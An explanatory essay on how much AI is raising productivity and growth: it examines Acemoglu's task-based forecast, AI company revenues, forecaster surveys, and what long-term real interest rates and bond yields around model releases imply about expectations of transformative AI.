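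A simple bottleneck is enough to produce a gap of this size. Suppose that writing code takes up 36% of the work behind a release, that design, testing and approval take up the other 64%, and that AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase). The whole job then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77%, of the time it used to, so the team can release 30% more software. The 180% is the largest effect the study found, so the true share of coding could be higher.

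The missing downloads matter even more for growth. Jones and Tonetti put software at about 2% of American GDP in their weak-links paper, so 30% more software of equal value would add about 0.6% to GDP. If nobody uses the additional releases, the gain is close to zero. Downloads could also be a poor measure of value, because a company may write a program for its own staff or improve one that customers already have. National accounts are little help, because statisticians value the software a firm writes for itself mostly by what it cost to write. A firm whose programmers start writing twice as much may therefore show no increase in measured output.

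Company-wide surveys show a similar pattern. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey reports that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Profit is an imperfect test of whether AI is cutting costs, because competition may force firms to pass their savings on to customers. But if AI were cutting costs substantially, some of those firms should have gained at least a temporary lead over their rivals, and the share reporting an effect on profit should have risen.

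Furman divides firms into three groups: those that are less productive for now because they employ people to work out how to use AI, those that hardly use it, and perhaps 10% that have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. If that 10% of firms produces a tenth of output and has become 20% more productive, total productivity is 2% higher, minus whatever the first group has lost. The effect could therefore be small today and much larger later, if other firms can copy the successful ones.

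### The revenue of AI companies

Christiano proposed using the revenue of general AI systems as an early sign of how takeoff will go. The most recent figures are large, but they are unaudited run rates. A run rate is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it exceeds the revenue earned over the past year.

| Company | Date | Annualised revenue | Source of the figure |
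|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6 billion | the company |
| OpenAI | 2025 | over $20 billion | the company |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | over $40 billion | press report |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | near $70 billion | unnamed sources, reported by Axios |
| Anthropic | end of July 2026 | over $65 billion | one unnamed source, reported by Reuters |

OpenAI's revenue is unlikely to have grown by about 75% in the seven weeks between the two 2026 reports, so at least one of them may be wrong or define revenue differently. If the latest figures are right, the two companies' combined revenue is about $135 billion, roughly 0.1% of world output.

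In Christiano's original calculation, the odds of a slow takeoff triple once AI companies reach $100 billion. They have probably reached that figure or soon will, though this is weak evidence against anyone who always expected trillions.

The rate of growth is more informative, and it suggests a faster takeoff. OpenAI's annualised revenue more than tripled between 2024 and 2025 and, according to the highest report, had more than tripled again by September 2026. In a simple model where total output is human output plus AI output, threefold annual growth in AI output separates slow from fast takeoff. If revenue tracks output, and if it kept growing faster than threefold a year until AI produced as much as people do, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test, even if revenue rose smoothly throughout. Combined revenue of $135 billion would pass $10 trillion after about four years of tripling.

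Few companies have kept growing at such a rate for so long, and none has done so from this size. But the example shows why high revenue alone isn't enough to judge how fast takeoff will be. High revenue makes a sudden takeoff from nothing less likely, while very rapid revenue growth makes a short takeoff more likely.

Revenue also provides a rough check on the productivity estimates, because customers presumably expect AI to be worth at least what they pay for it. The two companies' $135 billion equals about 0.4% of American GDP, although many of their customers are abroad. Furman's estimate of half a percentage point in total is therefore about the right size, unless customers are getting far more than they pay for or are wasting much of their money.

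### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known low forecast comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. He used a standard result in growth accounting, which says that when costs fall in a small part of the economy, total productivity rises by that part's share of the economy multiplied by the fall in costs. For example, if transport is 5% of the economy and its costs fall by 10%, productivity rises by 0.5%.

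He needed four numbers to apply this to AI:

- About 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic importance, are exposed to AI. This comes from a study that rated which tasks a language model could help people do much faster.
- Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of the exposed tasks within ten years. This comes from a study of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images.
- AI saves 27% of labour costs on those tasks, the average of the gains in two experiments, one on writing and one on customer service.
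- Labour makes up 53.5% of the cost of the tasks, so total costs fall by about 14.4%.

The first two numbers give the share of the economy that AI affects, 4.6%. Multiplying this by the 14.4% saving gives a productivity gain of 0.66%. Acemoglu thought the experiments had used unusually easy tasks, with clear measures of success, and allowing for harder ones lowered his estimate to just over 0.5%. He expected GDP to rise more than productivity, by roughly 1% to 1.5% over the decade, because firms would also invest in equipment.

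The table shows how the result changes with the inputs. Labour's share of costs stays at 53.5% throughout.

| Tasks exposed | Exposed tasks where firms use AI | Saving in labour costs | Productivity gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 40% | 23% | 27% | 1.3% | 0.13% |
| 20% | 100% | 27% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.7% | 0.65% |
| 60% | 80% | 80% | 21% | 1.9% |
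| 100% | 100% | 100% | 54% | 4.4% |

Because the inputs multiply, moderate changes to all of them matter much more than a large change to one. An optimist who roughly doubles each of the first three inputs gets a result about ten times Acemoglu's.

The 23% seems the weakest input. It comes from a study of which visual tasks were worth automating at the costs of the time, when building a computer vision system for a single firm was expensive. A language model needs far less adaptation for each customer, and the cost of a given level of performance has been falling quickly. Surveys by Bick and colleagues also suggest that the figure is too low. American workers used generative AI in 5.7% of their working hours in August 2025, whereas in Acemoglu's calculation AI affects 4.6% of the economy after a decade. This doesn't refute him, because hours with some AI help are not the same as tasks that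 AI has made 27% cheaper, but the spread of AI no longer looks like the main limit on his estimate.

The 27% saving could be too high, because the studies of programmers suggest that a large gain on one task can shrink a great deal before it reaches the final product. It could also be too low, because the experiments tested AI from early 2023 or before as an assistant to people. An AI agent that does the whole task could save far more than a quarter of the labour cost.

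In the bottom row, AI does every task for free, yet the formula gives a gain of only 54%, because labour is only 53.5% of costs. The formula is an approximation for small changes. Calculated exactly, removing 53.5% of costs would multiply productivity by 1/(1 − 0.535), or 2.15, which is growth of 8% a year for a decade, still well short of explosive growth of 30% a year. In the models where growth explodes, machines build more machines and discover better technology, and Acemoglu's formula includes neither process. His result is a forecast of what happens if AI remains an assistant for a limited set of tasks, so it isn't evidence against those models.

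### Other forecasts

The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) repeated the exercise in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* with other estimates of the same inputs. Their results range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. The bottom of the range is Acemoglu's estimate, and the median is close to the result in the table for inputs of 50%. When they instead assumed that AI would have effects like those of electricity in the 1920s or computers in the 1990s, they got 0.8 to 1.3 points a year.

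Two estimates of this kind can therefore differ tenfold even when they use the same method. Both sides took their inputs from published studies, and nobody could have known in 2024 which studies would best describe the AI of 2034. The range is wide mainly because the calculation multiplies several uncertain numbers.

Official forecasts fall between these extremes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimated in *Macroeconomic Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 Economies* (2025) that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in countries heavily exposed to it, such as the United States and Britain. The US Congressional Budget Office assumed an extra boost of only about 0.1 points a year in *The Budget and Economic Outlook: 2026 to 2036* (2026).

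Furman told Feng that his favourite forecast is for productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. The extra percentage point is twice what Cowen expects. After a decade, it would make output per hour about 10% higher than it would otherwise have been. That gain would be similar to the one from the computer revival, but far smaller than in Christiano's slow takeoff.

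All these forecasts describe a useful technology in an economy that works much as it does today. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares them with forecasts of explosive growth and attributes most of the difference to assumptions about AI. The low forecasts are based on the abilities of recent models, such as GPT-4 from 2023, and allow for slow adoption, while the high ones assume AGI that improves itself. Acemoglu could therefore be right about GPT-4 even if growth explodes after AGI. Wachter and Wachter, who infer future growth from how much companies invest in AI, also get much higher figures than the task-based studies.

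### What task-based estimates leave out

Estimates based on a list of present-day tasks leave out products that don't exist yet. An economist in 1990 could have estimated how much computers would save on typing and filing, but the calculation would have missed online search, smartphones and video calls. Some of AI's most valuable uses may also be things nobody currently pays anyone to do, such as giving every pupil a private tutor.

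Faster research is a more serious omission, because its effects accumulate. Suppose total factor productivity normally grows by 1% a year, and AI makes the research behind that growth a modest 20% more productive. Growth rises to 1.2%, and after ten years productivity is about 2% higher than it would have been. That is three times the gain from all the savings in Acemoglu's calculation.

A defender of the low estimates can reply that ten years is a short time for research to raise output. A drug that AI discovers in 2027 may not reach patients until the late 2030s, and companies need time to build factories and find customers for a new product. New products and faster research are therefore a stronger objection to using Acemoglu's figure for the 2040s than for the next few years. Software is the main exception, since a better algorithm can be in use within weeks.

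### What economists and forecasters expect

Economists surveyed about growth give forecasts close to the official ones. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed several dozen economists, along with AI specialists and people with good forecasting records. The median economist expected American GDP to grow by about 2.5% a year. Even in a scenario where AI progresses very rapidly, the economists' median forecast was between 3% and 4%.

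The second figure is more revealing because it implies that most of these economists doubt that highly capable AI would lead to explosive growth, so better AI alone wouldn't change their minds much. Like Cowen, they presumably expect bottlenecks and slow adoption to prevent most of the effect. A median also doesn't show the minority who expect far larger effects, whose views policymakers may need to consider.

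The institute's panel of AI experts doesn't expect AGI soon either. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Under the survey's demanding definition, AI must outperform the best tenth of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. If AGI does arrive by 2100, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. Anyone who expects AGI in the 2050s has little reason to predict explosive growth in the 2030s.

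However, forecasts of AI progress have a poor record, and they have mostly been underestimates. In one of the institute's tournaments, held in 2022, the median superforecaster gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median AI expert gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute has since said that its median expert still seems to substantially underestimate progress.

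Surveys also take a long time to appear. According to Sarma and colleagues, the most recent large survey of AI researchers available in early 2026 was conducted in 2023, and the journal article came out in October 2025. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than in the previous round, held about a year before, and the date for full automation of labour was 48 years earlier. Rewording a question could shift the answers by another ten to fifteen years. On the forecasting website Metaculus, where people can change their predictions at any time, the median date for the first general AI system moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April 2026, according to O'Neill and colleagues.

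When forecasts keep moving in the same direction, the forecasters are probably reacting to events too slowly. That is a good reason to expect AI to arrive earlier than the surveys suggest, but a much weaker reason to expect faster economic growth, because people who predicted growth of about 2% have so far been right, even as AI beat nearly everyone's expectations. CNA's *Fed must dig deep on AI impact to make right rate calls* reports two possible explanations for this gap, which Mary Daly, the president of the San Francisco Fed, gave in February 2026. AI's effects may already exist within individual companies but be too recent to appear in national figures, or the economy may need much more time to change.

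## What long-term interest rates say about expected AI progress

Long-term interest rates may be a better guide than surveys to how much growth informed people expect from AI, because investors who lend money for thirty years can lose a great deal if their forecast is wrong, while survey respondents lose nothing. Cowen relies on a similar idea when he points to the calm of financial markets.

The relevant rates are real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after expected inflation. Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) are US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields measure real rates directly. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, Halperin, an economist, put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%. That was the highest in at least twenty years, but far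 below what standard theory would predict if investors were confident of explosive growth.

### Why a boom or extinction would raise interest rates

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) considers two ways AI could transform the world. Either aligned AI, which does what people want, raises growth in world output above 30% a year, or unaligned AI kills everyone.

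People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them far richer or to kill them. Saving a thousand dollars for ten years does little for somebody who expects to be far richer by then and nothing for somebody who expects to be dead, so both would do better to spend the money now. If many people think this way, fewer want to lend and more want to borrow, so interest rates rise until enough people are willing to lend.

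Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and the interest rate is zero. If you borrow $10 today, you expect to repay $5. The loan stops being a bargain only when the interest rate reaches 100%.

Firms that expect high profits from AI also push rates up, because they borrow more to build data centres and buy equipment. Halperin regards this as a second channel that reinforces the first.

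The argument about death applies only to extinction. A catastrophe that destroys wealth but leaves survivors has the opposite effect, because people save more when they fear being poor.

### The Ramsey rule

Economists summarise the saver's side of the argument in the Ramsey rule:

*r* = ρ + *g*/σ

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and ρ combines impatience with the risk of death. The term σ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how willing people are to move spending between the present and the future when interest rates change.

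At σ = 1, someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much. If consumption grows by 30% in a year, a dollar next year is worth about 77 cents today (1/1.3), so a lender needs $1.30 back for each dollar lent to break even. Impatience adds ρ to the interest rate. If ρ is 1%, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

Economists disagree about σ, and their models usually set it between 0.2 and 2. Growth of 30% would imply a real interest rate of 61% at σ = 0.5 and 16% at σ = 2. Even 16% is more than three times any real rate in the bond data, where rates never exceeded 5%.

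The rule that high real interest rates reflect high expected growth applies to long-term rates. Over a year or two, central banks can hold real rates above or below their natural level, and rates held above that level slow growth.

### How much a bond yield reveals when the future is uncertain

The figure of 31% assumes that everybody knows explosive growth is coming. Uncertainty lowers it dramatically. The following illustration is not from the paper.

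Suppose a bond makes a single inflation-adjusted payment of $1,000 in 30 years. Consumption grows either by 1% a year throughout, or by 1% a year for ten years and then by 30% a year. With ρ = 1%, σ = 1 and continuous compounding, the bond is worth $549 today if growth stays at 1%. If explosive growth is certain, the 30-year rate is the average of ten years at 2% and twenty years at 31%, or about 21%, and the bond is worth less than $2.

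When investors don't know which future they will get, the price is the average of the two values, weighted by their probabilities.

| Chance that explosive growth starts in ten years | Price of the bond | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $549 | 2.0% |
| 20% | $439 | 2.7% |
| 50% | $275 | 4.3% |
| 90% | $56 | 9.6% |
| 100% | under $2 | 21.3% |

Nearly all of the bond's value comes from the possibility that growth stays normal, because that is when people will need the money. A 20% chance of a boom therefore lowers the price by about 20%, which adds only 0.7 percentage points to the yearly rate on a 30-year bond. In general, a probability *p* of an event that makes the bond nearly worthless adds about −ln(1 − *p*)/*T* to the yearly rate on a *T*-year bond.

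A low rate therefore shows that investors don't consider explosive growth nearly certain, but they might still give it a one-in-five chance. The 0.7-point rise from a 20% chance of the most extreme boom would also be hard to interpret. The 30-year rate would rise almost as much, by 0.5 points, if everyone were sure that Cowen is right and AI will add half a point a year to growth.

Yields on shorter bonds respond more to expectations about the near future. A 50% chance of explosive growth starting in three years would raise the 10-year rate from 2% to 7.7%, and a 20% chance would raise it to 3.9%, because the loss is spread over ten years instead of thirty. The 30-year rate would be about the same as in the table. A boom that might begin within a few years should therefore be visible in bond yields, while a moderate chance of one in the 2040s could easily go unnoticed.

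### Interest rates under different AI timelines

In an online post before the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish calculated what various AI forecasts would imply for the 30-year rate. They assumed that consumption grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives, and that there is then an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% and a 15% chance that everyone dies. The middle column of the table is an approximate calculation from these assumptions.

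| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Resulting chance within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 15% | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 30% | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 63% | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 88% | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 98% | 13.0 points |

The third row is based on a 2022 forecast by Ajeya Cotra. The actual 30-year rate was below zero in March 2022 and 1.6% at the end of that year. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors decisively rejected the idea that transformative AI would arrive within ten years, and didn't expect it as soon as Cotra did.

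The last two rows are weaker evidence against short timelines than they appear, because they assume that if AI hasn't arrived by the first date, its chance of arriving in each later year stays the same. Under that assumption, a 50% chance by 2032 implies an 88% chance by the early 2050s. Someone who thinks AI will either transform the economy by 2032 or stall for decades would predict a rise of only about 2.3 points.

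The calculation also shows that we can't tell from bonds whether investors expect AI to bring utopia or extinction. Changing the chance that AI is unaligned from 0% to 100% raises the predicted interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because a bond is worth almost nothing to people who are hundreds of times richer and nothing to people who are dead.

A more serious problem is that nobody can observe what the interest rate would be without AI. The model's estimate is 2.8%, but the actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.2 percentage points lower. This error is larger than the predicted effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Chow and colleagues reply that other factors, such as precautionary saving, explain the error and that the predicted increase matters more than the level. This is a reasonable defence of the very large increases in the bottom rows, but a weak defence of the small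 increases in the top rows.

### Evidence that growth expectations move interest rates

Chow and colleagues first compared real yields with later growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher yields on inflation-linked bonds at the end of a year preceded faster average output growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years.

The comparison covers few independent cases. The data begin between 1985 and 1999, depending on the country, so many of the 10-year periods overlap, and growth in the four economies tends to rise and fall together. Populations also aged during this time, which could have lowered both growth and interest rates. The paper describes the result as suggestive.

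The paper's main test uses surveys in which professional forecasters predicted inflation and growth over the next ten years in 89 countries. The paper takes real rates from inflation-linked bonds where they existed and elsewhere subtracts expected inflation from ordinary bond yields. It also subtracts an estimate of each government's default risk.

When forecasters raised their growth forecast by one percentage point, the real interest rate rose by about half a point on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1 point depending on the bonds and the period. The Ramsey rule predicts a full point at σ = 1, so the average corresponds to a σ of nearly 2. But changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in interest rates.

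If the same relationship held for transformative AI, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% would raise real rates by about 15 percentage points. This extrapolates far beyond the data. To avoid unusual cases, the estimate excludes observations in which expected growth changed by more than half a point between consecutive surveys, and transformative AI would change it by 28 points. The evidence supports the direction of the effect in ordinary times but offers little basis for estimating its size during explosive growth.

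A correlation between forecasts and interest rates also doesn't show which causes the other. The 2023 version of the paper proposes using patents to test this, because news of a valuable invention should raise expected growth without otherwise affecting interest rates. That version gives no results from the test.

There is no direct evidence of how people respond to extinction risk, because nobody can measure how the risk has varied, so Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the claim that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. But a person who expects to die alone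 may still save for their children, so the studies don't show how people would respond if they expected everyone to die.

### Why real rates have risen

The 30-year real rate rose from −0.4% at the start of 2022 to 1.6% at the end of the year and 2.75% by March 2026. Most of the increase came before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. Chow and colleagues attributed the 2022 rise mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and the response of central banks.

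The later rise of about 1.15 percentage points could reflect AI, but several other explanations fit just as well. If AI accounted for all of it, the formula for the bond's price implies that investors had come to see roughly a 30% chance of an explosion or extinction within a couple of decades.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, tested some of them. They used bond prices to make daily estimates of the natural rate, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had faded. Their four models remove the extra return investors demand for the risk of holding long-term bonds. On average, the estimates rose by 1.16 percentage points between their low in 2020 or 2021 and September 2025.

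Government borrowing is the most familiar explanation. More borrowing competes for the same savings, which pushes up interest rates, and projected American debt rose by about 20% of GDP during this period. Christensen and Rudebusch listed 52 days of budget news, such as election results and new cost estimates, and added up the changes in the natural rate over the three days around each. The sum was 0.23 percentage points, a fifth of the total change, and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They deliberately included many events, so they think even this share is probably too high.

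News from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, doesn't explain the rise in the natural rate either. Before 2020, nearly the whole decline in long-term rates had occurred in the three days around its policy meetings. Since then, the natural rate has fallen by 0.23 percentage points around the meetings while rising overall. Estimates of the natural rate also fell around the release of new AI models.

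The authors call the rise a puzzle. They suggest that Asian and oil-exporting countries may be buying fewer Western bonds, or that the inflation of the early 2020s made government debt seem less safe. Their method would also miss anything investors learned gradually. If the scale of the AI boom became clear through months of company reports, for example, its effect would fall outside the three-day periods.

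Investment in AI could also raise interest rates. Reuters reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend $7.6 trillion on it over five years, and Halperin thought that borrowing on this scale was probably already raising rates. But a company that borrows to build a data centre competes for savings even if lenders expect the economy to grow by only 2% a year, so a rise caused by such borrowing would not show that bond investors expect explosive growth.

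Central bankers disagree about AI's effect on the natural rate. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, raised his estimate of the rate modestly in 2025 because of higher productivity, and expects AI to increase investment and reduce saving. Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, argues that AI lowers costs and inflation, which would let the Fed keep interest rates lower without overheating the economy. Warsh's argument seems stronger for the next few years than for the long run, because people who expect to get much richer have less reason to save even if prices fall.

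Forecasters have only slightly raised the real policy rate they expect in the United States, from about 0.7% to 1% during 2026, according to the data company Haver Analytics. The Overshoot notes that real rates also rose during the productivity boom of the 1990s, from a higher level than recent yields. Today's rates would therefore be compatible with another such boom.

Slow changes in society can also move interest rates more than a substantial chance of explosive growth would. A Brookings summary of work by the economist Lukasz Rachel puts the natural rate in advanced economies between 0% and 1.2%, down from more than 7% in the early 1980s. The causes include weak productivity growth and longer lives, which make people save more for retirement. In the bond example, a 50% chance of explosive growth adds 2.3 points to the rate, less than half of that decline. Anyone inferring a probability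 from today's yield has to know the effect of all these other forces to within a fraction of a point.

Halperin makes a more limited claim in the interview, where he says that growth of 5% a year would be hard to detect in interest rates, but that 30% growth, or even 10%, would push them up a lot. He thinks very rapid growth is possible in the long run, but that market prices suggest it is unlikely in the next five or ten years, and perhaps the next twenty.

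### When people expect growth but still save

The Ramsey rule needs a further term when growth is uncertain. If the possible growth rates follow a bell curve with variance *V*, the rule becomes

*r* = ρ + *g*/σ − *V*/(2σ²)

The last term is negative because people save to protect themselves against bad outcomes. If growth typically differs from its expected rate by 20 percentage points, its variance is 0.04, and the term lowers the interest rate by 2 percentage points at σ = 1 and by 8 at σ = 0.5. News that AI has made both a boom and a slump more likely could therefore lower interest rates, even if expected growth rises.

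AI could make savers poorer, most obviously by taking their jobs. Suppose, in the bond example, that savers see a 20% chance of a boom that makes them rich and a 20% chance that AI leaves them half as rich as they would otherwise be. The bond is nearly worthless to them in the first case and twice as valuable as usual in the second. These effects cancel, so the 30-year rate stays at 2% even though savers see a 40% chance that AI will transform their lives.

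Chow and colleagues answered a version of this objection by arguing that asset prices roughly reflect investors' expectations, weighted by wealth. If a rich minority expects to become far richer, its wish to spend now will raise interest rates even if everyone else keeps saving. They also thought that 30% growth would be impossible without benefits for the whole economy.

The second reply seems weak. In the models where machines replace workers, output can grow explosively while nearly all the income goes to the machines' owners, unless governments redistribute it. The first reply is stronger, but how strong depends on how much the owners want to borrow. Workers who fear for their jobs want to lend, and if they want to lend more than the owners want to borrow, interest rates will fall.

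New goods create a different problem. Chow and colleagues cite the economist Philip Trammell, who showed that extra money can remain valuable however rich people get, if growth keeps producing new things to buy. Suppose AI is likely to lead to an expensive treatment that adds twenty healthy years of life. Someone who expects to be five times richer by then may still want to save for it. In that case, aligned AI would not raise interest rates by reducing saving, although the risk of extinction still would.

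Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) likewise objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The Ramsey rule treats an economy that makes ten times as many cars the same as one that cures ageing, but people would probably save very differently depending on which they expected.

A partial reply is that past growth also brought new goods, such as antibiotics and smartphones, yet real rates still tended to be higher where forecasters expected faster growth. New goods therefore don't seem to have completely cancelled the effect of expected growth on rates. Whether they would in an AI boom depends on what AI invents, which nobody can infer from bond yields.

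A related exception applies if people care only about how much they consume relative to others. A boom that made everyone ten times richer would then leave relative positions unchanged, so nobody would have a reason to save less. Few economists think people care only about status, but some concern for it would weaken the effect.

### Maresca's two models

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built two models of transformative AI that give opposite predictions about interest rates. One, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca 2025), assumes that AI takes over people's work and that the income goes to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of this AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives.

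Households therefore compete to accumulate wealth beforehand. Owning capital gives them income now and a larger share of AI labour later. They accept a lower income from capital to get that larger share, but somebody who lends money for consumption gives it up and demands high interest in return. If shares of AI labour are proportional to wealth, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16% before transformative AI exists, compared with about 3% without the competition.

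The second model gives the opposite result. In Maresca's summary, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets, rises from 6% to more than 20%. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if firms adopt AI very quickly.

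If consumption grows by 11% a year, the simple Ramsey rule with ρ = 1% and σ = 1 gives a safe rate of 12%. The rule treats the whole economy as one household. Maresca's second model has households in different positions, which appears to reverse the sign. If much of the gain goes to people who own the right assets, others have good reason to save in case they are left behind. The huge equity premium supports this explanation, because investors would refuse such high returns on shares only if they valued safety very highly.

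Households in the first model have a strong reason to demand high interest, because their wealth at one particular moment determines their income from AI. That assumption seems extreme, because people could probably still buy shares in AI companies after the technology arrived, and governments could tax the owners. If late buyers can get a reasonable price, households have less need to build up wealth before that moment, and interest rates rise less.

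The newsletter Blockworks quotes Maresca as saying that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". If both possibilities are realistic, we can't infer from a safe rate of 2.75% whether investors expect transformative AI. Rates might be low because investors expect ordinary growth, or because they expect rapid growth and fear missing out on it. A safe rate near zero combined with very high expected returns on shares would suggest the second explanation, but expected returns are much harder to measure than bond yields.

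The simple Ramsey argument is still the better guide to an imminent and widely shared boom. If nearly everyone expected to be ten times richer within a decade, few people would probably lend to the government at 2.75%.

### Could investors be wrong?

All these interpretations assume that bond prices reflect what well-informed people believe. According to the efficient market hypothesis, prices incorporate all public information, because anyone who spotted a mistake could profit by trading until it disappeared.

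Chow and colleagues estimate that a rise of three percentage points in long-term interest rates would reduce the value of US government bonds by at least $1 trillion, because existing bonds lose value when new ones pay more. Traders who borrowed such bonds, sold them and bought them back after the fall could keep some of that as profit. Chow and colleagues think professional investors would be unlikely to overlook so much money. They add that Christiano has written publicly about making this bet with 30-year government bonds.

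They also cite cases in which market prices seemed to reflect information the public didn't have. After the *Challenger* disaster, share prices apparently indicated which firm was responsible before any official finding. In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian noticed that the shares of lithium producers had risen by 461% after the first hydrogen bomb tests and correctly inferred that the bombs used lithium, which was secret.

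Both examples concern facts that some people already knew. Nobody knows whether AI will transform the economy by 2045, so no insider's trades could reveal the answer. Traders also learn quickly from bets that are settled within days, but few make enough thirty-year bets to learn from their mistakes. Chow and colleagues themselves list tests of long-term market forecasts as future research.

Being right about AI doesn't guarantee a profit either. A trader who bets on higher rates ten years too early may run out of money before they rise, because rates can fall in the meantime and lenders will then demand more collateral. The winnings would also arrive when they are least useful, since the trader would be rich anyway in a boom and nobody could spend them after extinction. To gain much from the bet, the trader needs other investors to change their minds well before the transformation.

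In Yudkowsky's scenario, the extreme case, AI kills everyone before bond investors notice anything. Chow and colleagues reply that this reason for not betting holds only if takeoff is very sudden and investors notice nothing until the end. They add that someone who believes this can borrow at today's low rates and spend the money now, for example on AI safety research, and benefit even if the market never corrects. But few people can borrow large sums for thirty years at close to the government's rate.

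Bond yields also depend on how many people hold these beliefs. Halperin notes that people in San Francisco are investing tens of billions of dollars in the belief that another industrial revolution is close. Private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds when Chow and colleagues made their estimate. A minority with tens of billions could be right about AI and still be too small to move yields much, especially since most of them would rather buy shares in AI companies than bet against government bonds.

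## How bond yields move when new AI models are released

So many things affect long-term interest rates that nobody can tell how much of their level comes from AI. Changes in rates when investors learn something new about AI are easier to interpret. According to the Ramsey rule, news that makes rapid growth or extinction more likely should raise yields. Long-term American yields have instead tended to fall by about 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) around the release of major AI models.

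### How an event study isolates AI news

An event study compares prices around the dates of particular news, here the release of AI models, with prices at other times. A single release shows very little, because inflation figures, wars and central banks also move yields in the same weeks. But if this other news is as likely to raise yields as to lower them, averaging over many releases cancels most of it out and leaves the effect of the AI news.

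Averaging never cancels the random moves in yields completely. Suppose yields typically move by 6 basis points a day in a random direction. Over 31 trading days, the moves typically add up to about 33 basis points (6 × √31), and the average of 30 separate periods of that length still typically differs from zero by about 6 basis points (33/√30). An average fall of 10 basis points would then be larger than chance usually produces, but not by much. If each period lasted 61 trading days, the average would typically differ from zero by nearly 9 basis points, so the same fall would be unremarkable.

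In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The latest version of the paper, from July 2026, covers releases from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They chose these four companies because their models most often ranked near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare different models' answers.

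They measured the change in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it, and again from 30 days before to 30 days after. The windows start early because outsiders often know about a model before its release. METR, for example, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

Treasury yields fell around the release of new AI models, on average by more than 10 basis points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks afterward. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Yields on inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS) fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

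Many of the windows overlap, especially in 2025, which contains 16 of the 30 dates. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash on 30 January 2025 and OpenAI released o3-mini the next day, so their effects on yields that week can't be observed separately. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to estimate the effects, assuming that every release has the same typical effect on each day of its window and that the effects of neighbouring releases add up. They then find the effects that best fit all the daily changes.

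### Testing for chance

In the permutation test, Andrews and Farboodi replaced the real release dates in each year with the same number of random trading days, recalculated the average change, and repeated this 5,000 times. If few of the random sets produce a change as extreme as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test assumes that release dates are effectively random within each year, which would be wrong if companies hurried out models in response to a rival's.

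The time-shift test allows for such races. Andrews and Farboodi kept the release dates fixed and shifted the bond yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days, so that each release was matched with yields from a different day. The test assumes that yields behave in much the same way throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of data after each release, so it leaves out the eight most recent release dates.

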